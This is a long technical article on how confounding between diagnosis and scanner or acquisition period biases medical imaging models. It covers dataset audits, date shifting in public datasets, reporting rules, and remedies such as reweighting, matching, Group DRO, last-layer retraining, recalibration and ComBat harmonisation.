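No accepted threshold separates a safe dataset from an unsafe one. A practical comparison is with the performance the team hopes to achieve. If the period alone has an AUC of 0.85 and good models of the disease usually reach 0.85, a high score on a random test set will say very little about the model. The audit's findings then point to different decisions:

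| Finding | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| A class is missing from a period | Collect the missing images, or restrict the study to periods that contain both classes |
| Strong association, period detectable | Collect more images in the smallest cells before training, and plan a matched test |
| Strong association, period not detected | Repeat with a stronger network and larger images before relying on the result |
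| Weak association, period detectable | Proceed, but repeat the audit whenever new images arrive |

The invented dataset falls in the second row. Every cell contains images, but only 100 show the rare class on the new scanner. At a hospital that sees 25 such patients a year, collecting another 100 would take four years, so the team would probably need images from other hospitals. They should request common-class images too, because if those hospitals sent only rare cases, the team would replace a link between disease and scanner with one between disease and hospital.

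If a dataset has no images of a class from a given period and none can be obtained, it may be better not to train a diagnostic model to compare that class with the others, because even a more complex network can't recover information that the dataset lacks.

### When the dates are missing

The second step is often impossible with public data, because curators remove or change dates to protect patients. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) did this in *MIMIC-CXR*, a dataset of 377,110 X-ray images taken in Boston between 2011 and 2016. They shifted all of each patient's dates by the same random amount, so that the year of the first admission fell between 2100 and 2200.

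Shifting each patient's dates by a different amount preserves the time between that patient's X-rays, which is useful for following a disease, but it loses the order of X-rays from different patients, the season and the day of the week. A 2011 image from one patient may be dated 2180, and a 2016 image from another may be dated 2120.

*BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* similarly reports using fictitious dates that keep the original intervals. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* also shifts the year at random, but preserves the day of the week and the approximate season. Drenkow and colleagues used MIMIC-III to test G-AUDIT on hospital records, but did not examine calendar year.

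Shifted dates can make a confounded dataset look safe. Suppose all the positive patients were X-rayed in 2016 and all the negative ones in 2011. If each patient's dates were then shifted by a random amount, both groups would be scattered over the same hundred years. A table of diagnosis by year would show almost no association, even though the confounding was complete. An auditor therefore has to find out how the curators treated the dates before interpreting any result. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases*, a review of timing problems in health records, also warns that shifting dates can disconnect data from important context.

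The pixels still carry traces of the acquisition period, so a model may be able to use information that the auditor no longer has. De-identification can also add a trace. Johnson and colleagues used software to find text burned into the X-rays and covered dates and patient identifiers with black boxes. If one machine printed more of this text than another, the boxes could help a network tell the machines apart. The files record whether the software found any text, so a team can include this as an attribute in the audit.

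MIMIC-CXR follows the Safe Harbor method of the US health privacy law HIPAA, which requires curators to remove the day and month from dates linked to a patient but generally lets them keep the year. The limits are stricter for people over 89, whose dates could reveal their age. As a compromise, MIMIC-IV, a later database of hospital records, gives a three-year window of real years for each patient alongside the shifted dates.

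Curators who can't release even that could run the audit themselves and publish the table of diagnosis by period. Very small counts might identify someone with a rare disease, but merging neighbouring years would reduce that risk. Merging could also hide a change within a period, so curators should avoid merging years across a scanner replacement. Scanner models and software versions can also stand in for dates if they are still in the files, but they won't reveal changes in patients or procedures.

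### What rules and reporting standards require

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers, analysed 37 in detail, and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging don't report or test for shortcuts. Current rules and checklists encourage researchers to describe their data, but they don't include a table of classes by acquisition period, which would reveal an association between the two.

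In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act governs the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Providers must document how they collected the data and where it came from, examine it for biases that could affect health and safety, and take steps to reduce those biases. The datasets must be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose and reflect the setting where it will be used. The article does not mention acquisition dates or scanners, but a strong correlation between diagnosis and scanner would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

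As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the current text of the Act before planning around either date.

The US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends, without legally requiring, that companies describe how they collected their training and test data and how well the data represent the intended patients and conditions of use. Equipment is relevant to this description, and a company could include counts by diagnosis and acquisition period.

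Researchers who publish their models can follow one of several checklists:

- **CLAIM**, for AI in medical imaging, calls for a description of how, where and when researchers identified eligible patients or images. Its 2024 update also covers the image acquisition protocol.
- **TRIPOD+AI**, for prediction models, calls for the start and end dates of data collection and a description of the patients from each data source.
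- **STARD-AI**, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, builds on an older checklist that calls for the setting, location and dates of recruitment.

*Biases in AI* lists the STARD and TRIPOD extensions among general checklists for avoiding bias. Their requirements for dates are useful, but authors can meet them with a range for the whole dataset, which isn't enough. For example, a paper using the breast thermography collection could truthfully report that its images dated from 2012 to 2020 without disclosing that year alone separated the classes almost perfectly.

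Separate date ranges for each class would have exposed that problem, but they can miss others. In the invented dataset, both classes include images from both scanners, so their date ranges could be identical even though 80% of the rare class and 10% of the common class came from the old machine. Image counts by class and scanner are needed to show this difference.

Documentation also has to reach the people who use the data. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that the chest X-ray collection CheXpert was first released without a datasheet, a standard document that describes how a dataset was made. Some of its creators later helped write one, but the original dataset doesn't link to it. To keep such information together, the researchers propose a continuously updated review of public datasets. Their demonstration links 16 datasets to 24 later findings or additions, such as newly discovered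 shortcuts.

A hospital considering a model can ask the developer for counts of patients by diagnosis, scanner and period, then compile the same counts from its own records. If most of the developer's positive cases came from a scanner that the hospital doesn't own, the advertised AUC may not apply there, and the hospital should test the model on its own patients before using it for diagnosis.

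## Balancing classes across acquisition periods

If diagnosis is associated with acquisition period and new images aren't immediately available, developers can still change how much each existing image counts in training. Giving every combination of class and period the same total weight can remove the association, as long as each combination contains some images. Balancing only the classes, the usual remedy for a rare class, increases how much a model gains from using acquisition period to predict diagnosis.

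### Why balancing the classes isn't enough

Oversampling balances two classes by showing the model the rare-class images more often. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) describes two other methods. Subsetting cuts every class to the size of the smallest, and upweighting multiplies the loss on the small class by a fixed factor. All three methods treat the images within a class alike, so they do not change the mix of scanners in each class.

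In the invented dataset, showing each rare-class image 19 times gives 9,500 examples of each class. The old scanner still supplies 80% of the rare class and 10% of the common class, so the likelihood ratio stays at 8. But phi rises from about 0.45 to 0.70.

Oversampling has a larger effect on the training loss. In the original dataset, relying on the scanner alone lowers the average loss by 0.062. After oversampling, it lowers the loss by 0.275, from 0.693 to 0.418, more than four times as much. Using real signs of disease also lowers the loss more, which is why balancing classes can help when there is no confounding. Here, balancing makes training favor both the signs of disease and the scanner differences more strongly.

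### Weights that remove the association

Suppose P(y) is the share of images with diagnosis y, P(t) is the share from period t, and P(y,t) is the share in that cell. If diagnosis and period were unrelated, the cell's share would be P(y)P(t). The developer can create this situation by multiplying the loss on each image by

w(y,t) = P(y)P(t) / P(y,t)

because P(y,t) × w(y,t) = P(y)P(t). Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use these weights where a label and an irrelevant attribute are correlated but neither causes the other. They prove that the best possible predictor in the reweighted population relies only on features that the label itself produces.

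| Cell | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare class, old scanner | 400 | 0.169 | 67.5 |
| Rare class, new scanner | 100 | 4.325 | 432.5 |
| Common class, old scanner | 950 | 1.350 | 1,282.5 |
| Common class, new scanner | 8,550 | 0.961 | 8,217.5 |

The rare class now makes up 5% of the weighted count on each scanner, so recognising the scanner no longer helps a model predict the class. A developer who also wants the classes to have equal total weight can multiply both rare-class weights by 19 without restoring the association between scanner and class.

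The cost is that 100 images carry 86.5% of the rare class's weight. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) measures this kind of loss with Kish's formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For the rare class it gives

500² / (400 × 0.169² + 100 × 4.325²) ≈ 133

An average over the 500 weighted images is therefore about as precise as one over 133 equally weighted images, while the 9,500 images in the common class still count as about 9,370. Makar and colleagues point out that reweighting alone would remove the dependence on the shortcut if data were unlimited, but it makes the results more variable in real samples.

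Capping the largest weights is a compromise. With a cap of 2, the rare images would count as about 174 images, but old-scanner images would still make up 1.9 times as large a share of the rare class as of the common class.

The formula keeps the dataset's overall mix of scanners, but the developer can choose a different mix. Any mix removes the association between class and scanner if it is the same in both classes.

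| Old-scanner share in both classes | Effective rare-class images | Effective common-class images |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5%, as in the dataset | 133 | 9,372 |
| 50% | 320 | 3,420 |
| 80% | 500 | 1,474 |

Taking 80% of each class from the old scanner avoids discarding any rare-class images, because the rare class already has that mix. But most training images would then come from a scanner the hospital has replaced. If the model will run only on the new scanner, the 100 rare-class images from that scanner are still the most relevant evidence, however the images are weighted.

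Dates are harder to weight than scanners because they are continuous, and splitting 20 years into short periods leaves almost no images for some combinations of period and diagnosis. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses permutation weighting, which can handle continuous attributes. The developer copies the dataset and shuffles the diagnoses in the copy, which breaks any link with the date. A simple classifier then learns to tell original pairs of date and diagnosis from shuffled ones, and each image's weight is the odds that its pair came from the shuffled copy. Pairs that are frequent only because date and diagnosis are associated get low weights.

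### Discarding, matching and repeating images

Subsampling removes the association by discarding images. The strictest version keeps 100 images from each cell of the invented dataset, or 400 out of 10,000. Matching discards fewer images. The developer keeps every rare-class image and, for each one, selects common-class images from the same scanner. Selecting two for each rare-class image gives 800 old and 200 new common-class images, and 1,500 images in total. Both methods require the period of every training image, but not of the images the model is later used on in the clinic.

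Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tested subsampling while keeping the training sets similar in size. They trained one network on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR in which pneumonia was perfectly correlated with the patient's sex, and another on a set subsampled so that the two were unrelated. On test data without the correlation, the first network had an AUC of 0.53 and the second 0.78. The same comparison in CheXpert gave 0.63 and 0.82. They warn that resampling is hard to extend to many institutions, particularly if the developer doesn't know how common the disease will be or has too few images to discard any.

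Results for hospitals are less consistent. Compton and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Adding X-rays from a second hospital to the training data lowered it in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test images included that hospital. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose in the two groups where the hospital predicted the correct diagnosis and fell in the other two, as it would if the network had learned to recognise the hospital.

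Compton and colleagues then discarded images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This often helped, but sometimes worst-group accuracy was lower than after training on images from one hospital, or from both without balancing. The smaller number of images may explain part of the drop. A network can also benefit from recognising the hospital even when disease rates are equal, for example if the same shade of grey means different things on two machines.

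Oversampling by cell repeats images from the smaller cells, so it discards no images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* tested it on two tasks in which 95% of the training images followed the shortcut. One task was detecting fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The other was detecting drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated acquisition noise. In test data where the link between shortcut and label was reversed, oversampling raised the AUC from 0.46 to 0.84 for lung fluid and from 0.74 to 0.90 for drusen.

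After oversampling, the networks still contained information about the shortcut. In the retinal task, a simple classifier trained on the features used for diagnosis detected whether an image had been filtered with 80% accuracy, compared with 84% before oversampling. The classes in these experiments were also the same size. In the invented dataset, oversampling the rare class on the new scanner to match the largest cell would require showing each of its 100 images about 86 times per round of training, so a large network could easily memorise them.

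### Training for the worst-performing cell

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. It repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the average loss in each cell.
2. Raise the weights of the cells with high losses, usually by multiplying each weight by an exponential function of the loss, and rescale them to add up to one.
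3. Update the network using the weighted loss.

Group DRO aims to minimise the highest average loss in any cell, rather than the average over all images. It requires a period label for every training image. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* notes that it also needs separate groups, so it can't use a continuous date directly, and that it often struggles when a group is small. If a network memorises the 100 rare-class images from the new scanner, its training loss on them will be almost zero, so Group DRO will reduce their weight even if the network can't recognise the disease in new patients.

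Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't need period labels for the training images. The developer trains one model briefly, finds the training images it misclassifies, and trains a second model with more weight on those images. The idea is that the first model will learn the shortcut and fail on the exceptions.

Class imbalance can make this approach fail. In the invented dataset, a model that uses only the scanner gives old-scanner images a 29.6% chance of showing the rare disease. With the usual 50% cutoff, it assigns every image to the common class, so its errors are exactly the 500 rare-class images. Giving those images more weight only balances the classes, which increases how much a model gains by relying on the scanner.

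If the developer balances the classes first, the same kind of model predicts the rare class for old-scanner images and the common class for new-scanner images, so its errors are the exceptions that JTT must upweight. Multiplying their weight by six would remove the association, while a larger factor would reverse it. The developer therefore still needs some images with known periods to choose the factor.

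Average accuracy can be high even when a model fails completely in one cell. *SpurCon* (2026), which proposes another method for reducing reliance on shortcuts, compares it with a simple classifier on skin images from ISIC 2020. The simple classifier had higher average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was zero.

Comparisons between methods also depend on tuning. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) ran Group DRO and JTT with their developers' recommended settings, without tuning them for its own data. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, ran 50 tuning trials because small changes in settings can greatly affect such methods. They say existing methods have had partial success, which varies widely between datasets and types of shortcut.

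### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer weights the features from earlier layers and combines them into a score. If those features already describe the disease well, changing the weights may be enough to reduce the network's reliance on acquisition period. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed a method for this called deep feature reweighting. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small held-out set with the same number of images for each combination of class and period. Only the held-out set needs period labels.

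In 2020, Jabbour and colleagues used last-layer training differently, learning the features from data without the shortcut and training the last layer on confounded data. They first trained their network on two large public X-ray collections, then trained it to detect pneumonia in patients from a Michigan hospital, after removing the link in that data between pneumonia and the attribute they were studying. They froze these features and trained only the last layer to detect heart failure, using patients in whom heart failure was perfectly correlated with that attribute.

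With age as the attribute, the AUC on 111 test patients was 0.84 (interval 0.73 to 0.92), compared with 0.66 (0.54 to 0.77) when all the layers were trained on the confounded data. Both intervals were wide.

They also tested an artificial acquisition effect, using image filters of different strengths. The unconfounded comparison had an AUC of 0.82.

| How easily a network could recognise the filter | AUC, all layers trained | AUC, last layer only |
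|---|---|---|
| Hard (AUC 0.73) | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Moderate (0.85) | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Easy (0.98) | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Last-layer training helped least when the filter was easiest to recognise, which is a concern because networks can often identify scanners almost perfectly. The method also depends on the first task being free of the shortcut. When Jabbour and colleagues strongly linked pneumonia to one of the two more recognisable filters, most of the benefit disappeared.

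In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that deep feature reweighting on medical data can improve accuracy for the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Kina and Petersen compared it with a simpler correction that leaves the whole network unchanged. Their task was to detect a collapsed lung in CheXpert images, with chest drains as the shortcut. In the training data, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the others.

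| Method | AUC when the drain suggests the right answer | AUC when it suggests the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Separate recalibration for each group | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Recalibration starts from the observation that a well-calibrated model gives higher scores to a group in which the disease was more common during training. The correction converts every group's scores to the same assumed disease rate. In terms of odds, the formula is

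new odds = old odds × (chosen disease odds / group's disease odds in training)

In the invented dataset, the odds of the rare disease are 8:19 on the old scanner and 1:85.5 on the new one. To bring both to 1:19, the developer divides the predicted odds by 8 for old-scanner patients and multiplies them by 4.5 for new-scanner patients. The model that combined the scanner with a genuine sign of disease gave patients with the sign a probability of 68% on the old scanner and 5.5% on the new one. After the correction, patients with the sign get 21% on either scanner and patients without it get 2.8%, so the model ranks patients by the sign alone.

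The correction works perfectly here because the invented model combines the two pieces of evidence as probability theory prescribes. A real network may not do this, and if a shortcut has kept it from learning to recognize the disease at all, recalibration can't fix that. The method also requires knowing each new patient's group. The image file usually records the scanner, but the method has no correction for a scanner that was absent from training.

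Kina and Petersen's result is promising, but their test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis. After recalibration, two foundation models had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.76 on images that showed both a drain and a collapsed lung or neither, and 0.85 to 0.90 on images that showed only one of the two. The correction may have been too strong, or collapsed lungs may be harder to see once a drain has treated them.

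### Adding healthy controls from another collection

Attempts to balance classes can introduce confounding. Patil and Ford (2024), in *Parkinson's Disease Recognition Using Decorrelated Convolutional Neural Networks*, began with functional MRI scans from 164 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 healthy controls, all from a single collection, the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI).

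An ordinary network classified nearly every image as Parkinson's. Oversampling the controls raised balanced accuracy only to 53%, since copying scans of the same few people adds no new information about healthy brains. Patil and Ford therefore added 215 controls from a study of frontotemporal dementia.

| | PPMI | Added collection |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 164 | 0 |
| Healthy controls | 19 | 215 |

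This evened out the classes but left one combination of diagnosis and collection with no people. Both collections used the same model of Siemens scanner, but with different settings, including slice thickness and the time between measurements. Labeling everyone in PPMI a patient and everyone else healthy would be correct for 379 of the 398 people, or 95.2%. The ordinary network was 94.7% accurate, and its features predicted the scanner settings with 100% accuracy.

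Patil and Ford recognised the problem and added a penalty to training that discouraged features correlated with the scanner. They applied it only to healthy controls, because only controls came from both collections. Applying it to everyone would also have penalised real signs of Parkinson's disease, since all the patients came from PPMI. They gave the 19 original controls extra weight and tried three measures of scanner differences:

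| Training | Accuracy for Parkinson's | Accuracy for scanner |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.7% | 100% |
| Penalty based on voxel size | 80.5% | 83.1% |
| Penalty based on a scanner classifier's features | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Penalty based on signal variation over time | 65.8% | 63.1% |

Patil and Ford prefer the penalty based on a scanner classifier's features and conclude that it removes scanner bias without greatly affecting accuracy. But accuracy for Parkinson's falls almost in step with accuracy for the scanner, which could mean that much of the diagnostic performance came from recognising the collection. The penalty may also have lowered diagnostic accuracy by removing real signs of disease.

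Comparing patients and controls within PPMI would help distinguish these explanations, but a 15% test set would contain only about three of the 19 controls. The experiment examined scanner settings and collections, not acquisition dates.

### Why no weighting can fill an empty cell

Weighting can make existing images count for more, but it cannot compensate for a class that has no images from a given acquisition period. The formula for the weights would also divide by zero for that combination. Makar and colleagues rule out this case with an overlap assumption, which requires that the training data contain every combination of label and attribute that would occur if the two were independent.

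A more complex model can't solve the problem either. Suppose part of an image has an average brightness of 10 in healthy patients and 13 in sick patients on the old scanner, and 14 in healthy patients on the new one. The dataset has no sick patients on the new scanner. If changing the scanner adds 4 for everyone, sick patients on the new scanner should average 17. But if the new detector can't record values above 15, they can average at most 15, which is at most 1 above the healthy average instead of 3. The existing images fit both possibilities equally well.

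Under complete confounding, the dataset would contain only sick patients on the old scanner, with a value of 13, and healthy patients on the new scanner, with a value of 14. The same images could result if the disease adds 3 and the new scanner adds 4, if the disease adds nothing and the new scanner adds 1, or from any number of other combinations.

The developer therefore needs either new images or an assumption from outside the dataset. Patil and Ford in effect assume that scanner settings affect patients and controls in the same way. Jabbour and colleagues assume that features useful for pneumonia are also useful for heart failure, and they could learn those features from pneumonia data without the shortcut. Such assumptions may be reasonable, but the developer can't test them with the confounded dataset.

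Restricting the study to a period that contains both classes avoids the problem, but gives no evidence about performance in the other period.

### Finding images for the missing cell

The most reliable solution is to collect real images for the missing or smallest cell. Their source matters more than their number. In the invented dataset, adding 100 rare-class images from the new scanner would raise the effective number of rare-class images from 133 to 263, while adding 100 from the old scanner would raise it only to 136.

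In pathology, laboratories can rescan old slides on a current machine. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to do this for prostate biopsies. The largest collection, from Stockholm, includes slides scanned on different machines between 2014 and 2023. A subset of 287 slides has images from five scanners, so the researchers can check whether a model's diagnosis changes when only the scan does.

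The team plans to train on repeated scans, except those from one scanner reserved for testing, and to choose training images so that diagnosis isn't correlated with laboratory or scanner. Staff washed and rescanned slides from two of the collections where pathologists had drawn on the tissue with a pen, often to mark cancer. The team also plans to rescan 119 slides repeatedly over time, which should give unusually direct evidence about acquisition date, although the slides will also age. The publication is a study protocol, so it contains no results on whether these measures work.

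Rescanning can create a new shortcut if the laboratory does it for only one class. If the images in the invented example were tissue slides, the laboratory would need to rescan all 1,350 slides from the old scanner, including the 950 from the common class. Even then, the rare-class slides would be older on average, and fading could reveal their age. Matching the two classes by year of preparation would reduce this problem.

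Past patients can't be rescanned in the same condition. Their disease may have progressed or responded to treatment, and some will have died. A new CT or X-ray would also expose patients to radiation just to improve a dataset.

If a generative model is trained without any images of the rare disease from the new scanner, its synthetic images depend on an assumption about how the disease would look there. This is the same kind of untestable assumption that a statistical correction requires. If a few real images from that scanner are available, the model can learn from them, but its output may reproduce their accidental features.

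Synthetic images can also have artifacts of their own. Patil and Ford tried SMOTE, which creates new examples by interpolating between existing ones, to add healthy controls to PPMI, but the network still recognised only 8.6% of control images as healthy. Averaging two images with independent noise reduces the noise by about 29%, so interpolated images can look unusually smooth. If only the rare class contains them, a network can learn to associate smoothness with that class.

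A developer who uses synthetic images should therefore include the same share of them in every cell and test the model only on real images. That test requires real rare-class images from the new scanner, so the developer still has to collect some.

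## Removing acquisition signals from images and learned features

Instead of weighting or matching images, a developer can try to remove traces of the acquisition period from the pixels or from the features that a network computes. This discards no images, which helps when the rare class has only a few hundred. But it is least reliable when diagnosis and period are strongly linked, which is when developers need it most. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from studies of differences between hospitals, scanners and laboratory batches rather than between dates.

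### Making images look alike

Intensity normalisation is the simplest correction. The developer subtracts an image's average brightness from every pixel and divides by the standard deviation, so that all images have the same average and contrast. This does not remove differences in noise, texture or posture. Dack and Dai's network still classified chest X-rays by source almost perfectly after a similar step, and more elaborate corrections left photoacoustic devices just as recognisable.

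Stain normalisation does a similar job for tissue slides, which laboratories usually colour with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. Reinhard's method gives each slide the same average and spread of colour as a reference slide. Macenko's method estimates how much of each dye every pixel contains, then redraws the slide in the reference slide's colours.

Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, tested Macenko stain normalisation on colon and stomach cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They extracted features from the slides with three pretrained networks, then trained classifiers to identify the site that supplied the tissue. Normalisation left the AUC at about 0.96 for the colon slides, which came from 14 sites, and lowered it only from about 0.98 to 0.96 for the stomach slides, which came from 12.

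Stain normalisation can still make a model more accurate. *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested prostate cancer networks on slides from an outside hospital. Normalising those slides raised the accuracy of ordinary networks by 7.5 percentage points. Unfamiliar colours had apparently caused errors, and a network can stop making those errors and still recognise which hospital a slide came from.

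*SemaNorm* (2026) reports that conventional normalisation methods shift the features of foundation models even when those models already cope well with stain differences. This suggests that normalisation changes some tissue information as well as colour.

### How ComBat works

ComBat corrects numerical features instead of pixels. Statisticians developed it for gene measurements, and researchers now apply it to brain measurements and network features. Murchan and colleagues write the model as

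Y_ijg = α_g + γ_ig + δ_ig × ε_ijg

Y_ijg is the value of feature g in image j from batch i, where a batch can be a scanner, a hospital or an acquisition period. α_g is the feature's overall average, γ_ig is the amount by which the batch shifts it, and δ_ig is the factor by which the batch stretches the random variation ε_ijg. This is a location-and-scale model, because γ moves the values and δ spreads them out. The correction reverses both effects:

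Y*_ijg = (Y_ijg − α̂_g − γ̂_ig) / δ̂_ig + α̂_g

The hats mark estimates from the data. Suppose a feature averages 50 overall, but one scanner adds 6 and doubles the spread. A value of 60 from that scanner becomes (60 − 50 − 6) / 2 + 50 = 52. Estimates from a small batch are noisy, so ComBat pulls them towards the typical shift and change in spread across all features in that batch.

ComBat hid the tissue's source site much better than stain normalisation did. The AUC for recognising the site fell to between 0.51 and 0.59 in five of six combinations of cancer and pretrained network, but was still 0.89 in the sixth. With one of the networks, the AUC for predicting colon cancer patients' race, which was strongly linked to site, fell from 0.84 to 0.47. The AUC for microsatellite instability, a genetic feature with no significant link to site, stayed at 0.67.

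A good correction should behave this way, but this one did not clearly help on slides from an outside collection. The AUC for microsatellite instability fell from 0.85 to 0.82 and the AUC for one gene mutation rose from 0.62 to 0.69, both with wide intervals.

Foundation models trained on huge slide collections still need a remedy for acquisition signals. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) could recover the medical centre for most image patches from every model they tested in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*.

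Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tried ComBat on six such models. They trained classifiers on slides where diagnosis and hospital were linked at one of five strengths, from none to complete, and tested them on slides where the two were not linked. The score was essentially balanced accuracy averaged over the five strengths. ComBat lowered it in 34 of 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset. The average change was only −0.63 percentage points, but individual results ranged from a gain of 7.8 points to a loss of 8.5.

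### Why erasing the period can erase the disease

The main objection to these corrections has four steps:

1. In the training data, diagnosis and acquisition period go together.
2. Real signs of disease therefore help to predict the period, even if both scanners produce identical images.
3. A method that removes whatever predicts the period will remove some of those signs.
4. The developer can protect them by telling the method each patient's diagnosis. But errors in the correction can then create false differences between sick and healthy patients, and nobody knows a new patient's diagnosis in advance.

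We can check the third step in the invented dataset. Suppose again that healthy patients have an average brightness of 10 on the old scanner, the disease adds 3 and the new scanner adds 4. About 30% of old-scanner patients are sick, compared with 1% of new-scanner patients, so the scanner averages are 10.9 and 14.0. Setting both averages to zero removes a gap of 3.1 instead of 4, because the old scanner's larger share of sick patients raises its average. Sick and healthy patients then differ by 2.4 on average, instead of the 3 that the disease adds.

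With two classes, this kind of centring always leaves a share of 1 − φ² of the true difference:

| How the two classes divide between periods | Phi | Share of the disease difference left |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 0 | 100% |
| 75/25 and 25/75 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 85/15 and 15/85 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 95/5 and 5/95 | 0.9 | 19% |
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 1 | 0% |

The invented dataset has a phi of 0.45 and keeps 80%. If the developer first balances the classes by repeating rare-class images, phi rises to 0.70 and the dataset keeps only about half. Balancing the classes and then removing acquisition signals can therefore do harm, even though each step seems sensible by itself.

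In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) measured this loss on real data. They selected people so that the target was either strongly linked to the site or not linked at all, then ran ComBat without giving it the target. The first two tasks used brain scans and the third used blood tests.

| Task | Linked: uncorrected | Linked: ComBat | Not linked: uncorrected | Not linked: ComBat |
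|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Dementia or mild impairment | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Death from sepsis | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The figures are AUCs. Part of each drop may be desirable, since the test data shared the link and an uncorrected model could score higher by recognising the site. But an AUC of 0.70 for sex is far below the 0.92 that models reached without any link, so ComBat must also have removed real signal. In another experiment, each of four sites supplied a different age group. After ComBat, the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone, and its typical error rose from 6 years to 16. Where there was no link, ComBat neither harmed nor improved the predictions.

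### Protecting the diagnosis can invent differences

Given the diagnoses, ComBat can estimate the effects of disease and batch together and remove only the batch effect. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, explain why this can give misleading results. The estimated batch effect always contains some error, and the correction applies the same error to every sample in the batch. When one batch holds mostly patients and the other mostly controls, the error looks like a difference between patients and controls.

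They measure the problem by comparing two sample sizes. If batch i contains n_iA patients and n_iB controls, the information it provides about their difference is

ν_i = 1 / (1/n_iA + 1/n_iB)

Summing this over batches gives the effective sample size ν. An analyst who treats the corrected data as free of batch effects will use the class totals, which give ν₀ = 1 / (1/n_A + 1/n_B). In the invented dataset, ν is 380 and ν₀ is 475, so ν/ν₀ is 0.80. With two classes, this ratio equals 1 − φ², so the same formula gives both the loss without protection and the overconfidence with protection.

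Nygaard and colleagues simulated random gene measurements with no real difference between two groups, which they split 1:5 and 5:1 between two batches. After they applied ComBat, set to preserve group differences, far too many genes appeared to differ. Simulating 1,200 samples instead of 12 did not solve the problem, because it depends on the balance of the design, not the sample size.

They also reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, in which some batches contained only one of the two. When they used ComBat to correct for batch while preserving group differences, 2,011 genes differed significantly between the drugs. When they instead included batch in the statistical test, only 11 did. These experiments used gene data, but a classifier trained on image features corrected in the same way could learn the same kind of false difference.

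### How much overlap is enough

The objection is weaker when both classes occur in both periods, because the developer can then compare scanners among patients with the same diagnosis. In the brightness example, the new scanner adds 4 for both healthy and sick patients. Subtracting 4 from every new-scanner image removes the scanner effect and keeps the whole disease effect of 3. This works if the scanner affects both classes alike, but it can't work if either class has no images from one of the periods.

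Checking for overlap between batches also helps when the overlap is only partial. *How causal perspectives can inform neuroscience data analysis* (2025) simulated two batches and gradually increased the difference between them in one characteristic. Whenever the overlap was incomplete, correction methods that accounted for it did better than methods that ignored it.

No study has established the minimum balance needed for correction. Nygaard and colleagues consider moderate imbalance unproblematic but think severe imbalance could hugely influence the results. A phi of up to about 0.5 looks manageable, since three quarters of the disease difference would remain even after a correction that ignored the diagnosis. At 0.8 to 0.9, the levels in the dementia and sex experiments, such a correction did serious damage. There is little direct evidence for the range in between.

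The number of scans in the smallest scanner-and-diagnosis group also matters. In Saqib and Horovitz (2024), *Harmonization for Parkinson’s Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification*, the results varied widely when the data included a scanner with few scans, so the researchers used only scanners with at least ten patients and ten healthy volunteers. This is a practical minimum for fitting ComBat and doesn't guarantee an accurate correction.

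### Keeping test patients out of the correction

ComBat estimates its shifts and scales from averages across patients. If those averages include test patients, the test no longer simulates using the model on a new patient. In each round of cross-validation, the developer should therefore estimate the correction from the training patients alone and apply it unchanged to the held-out patients. The same applies to any other correction fitted to data, including a stain reference chosen by comparing slides.

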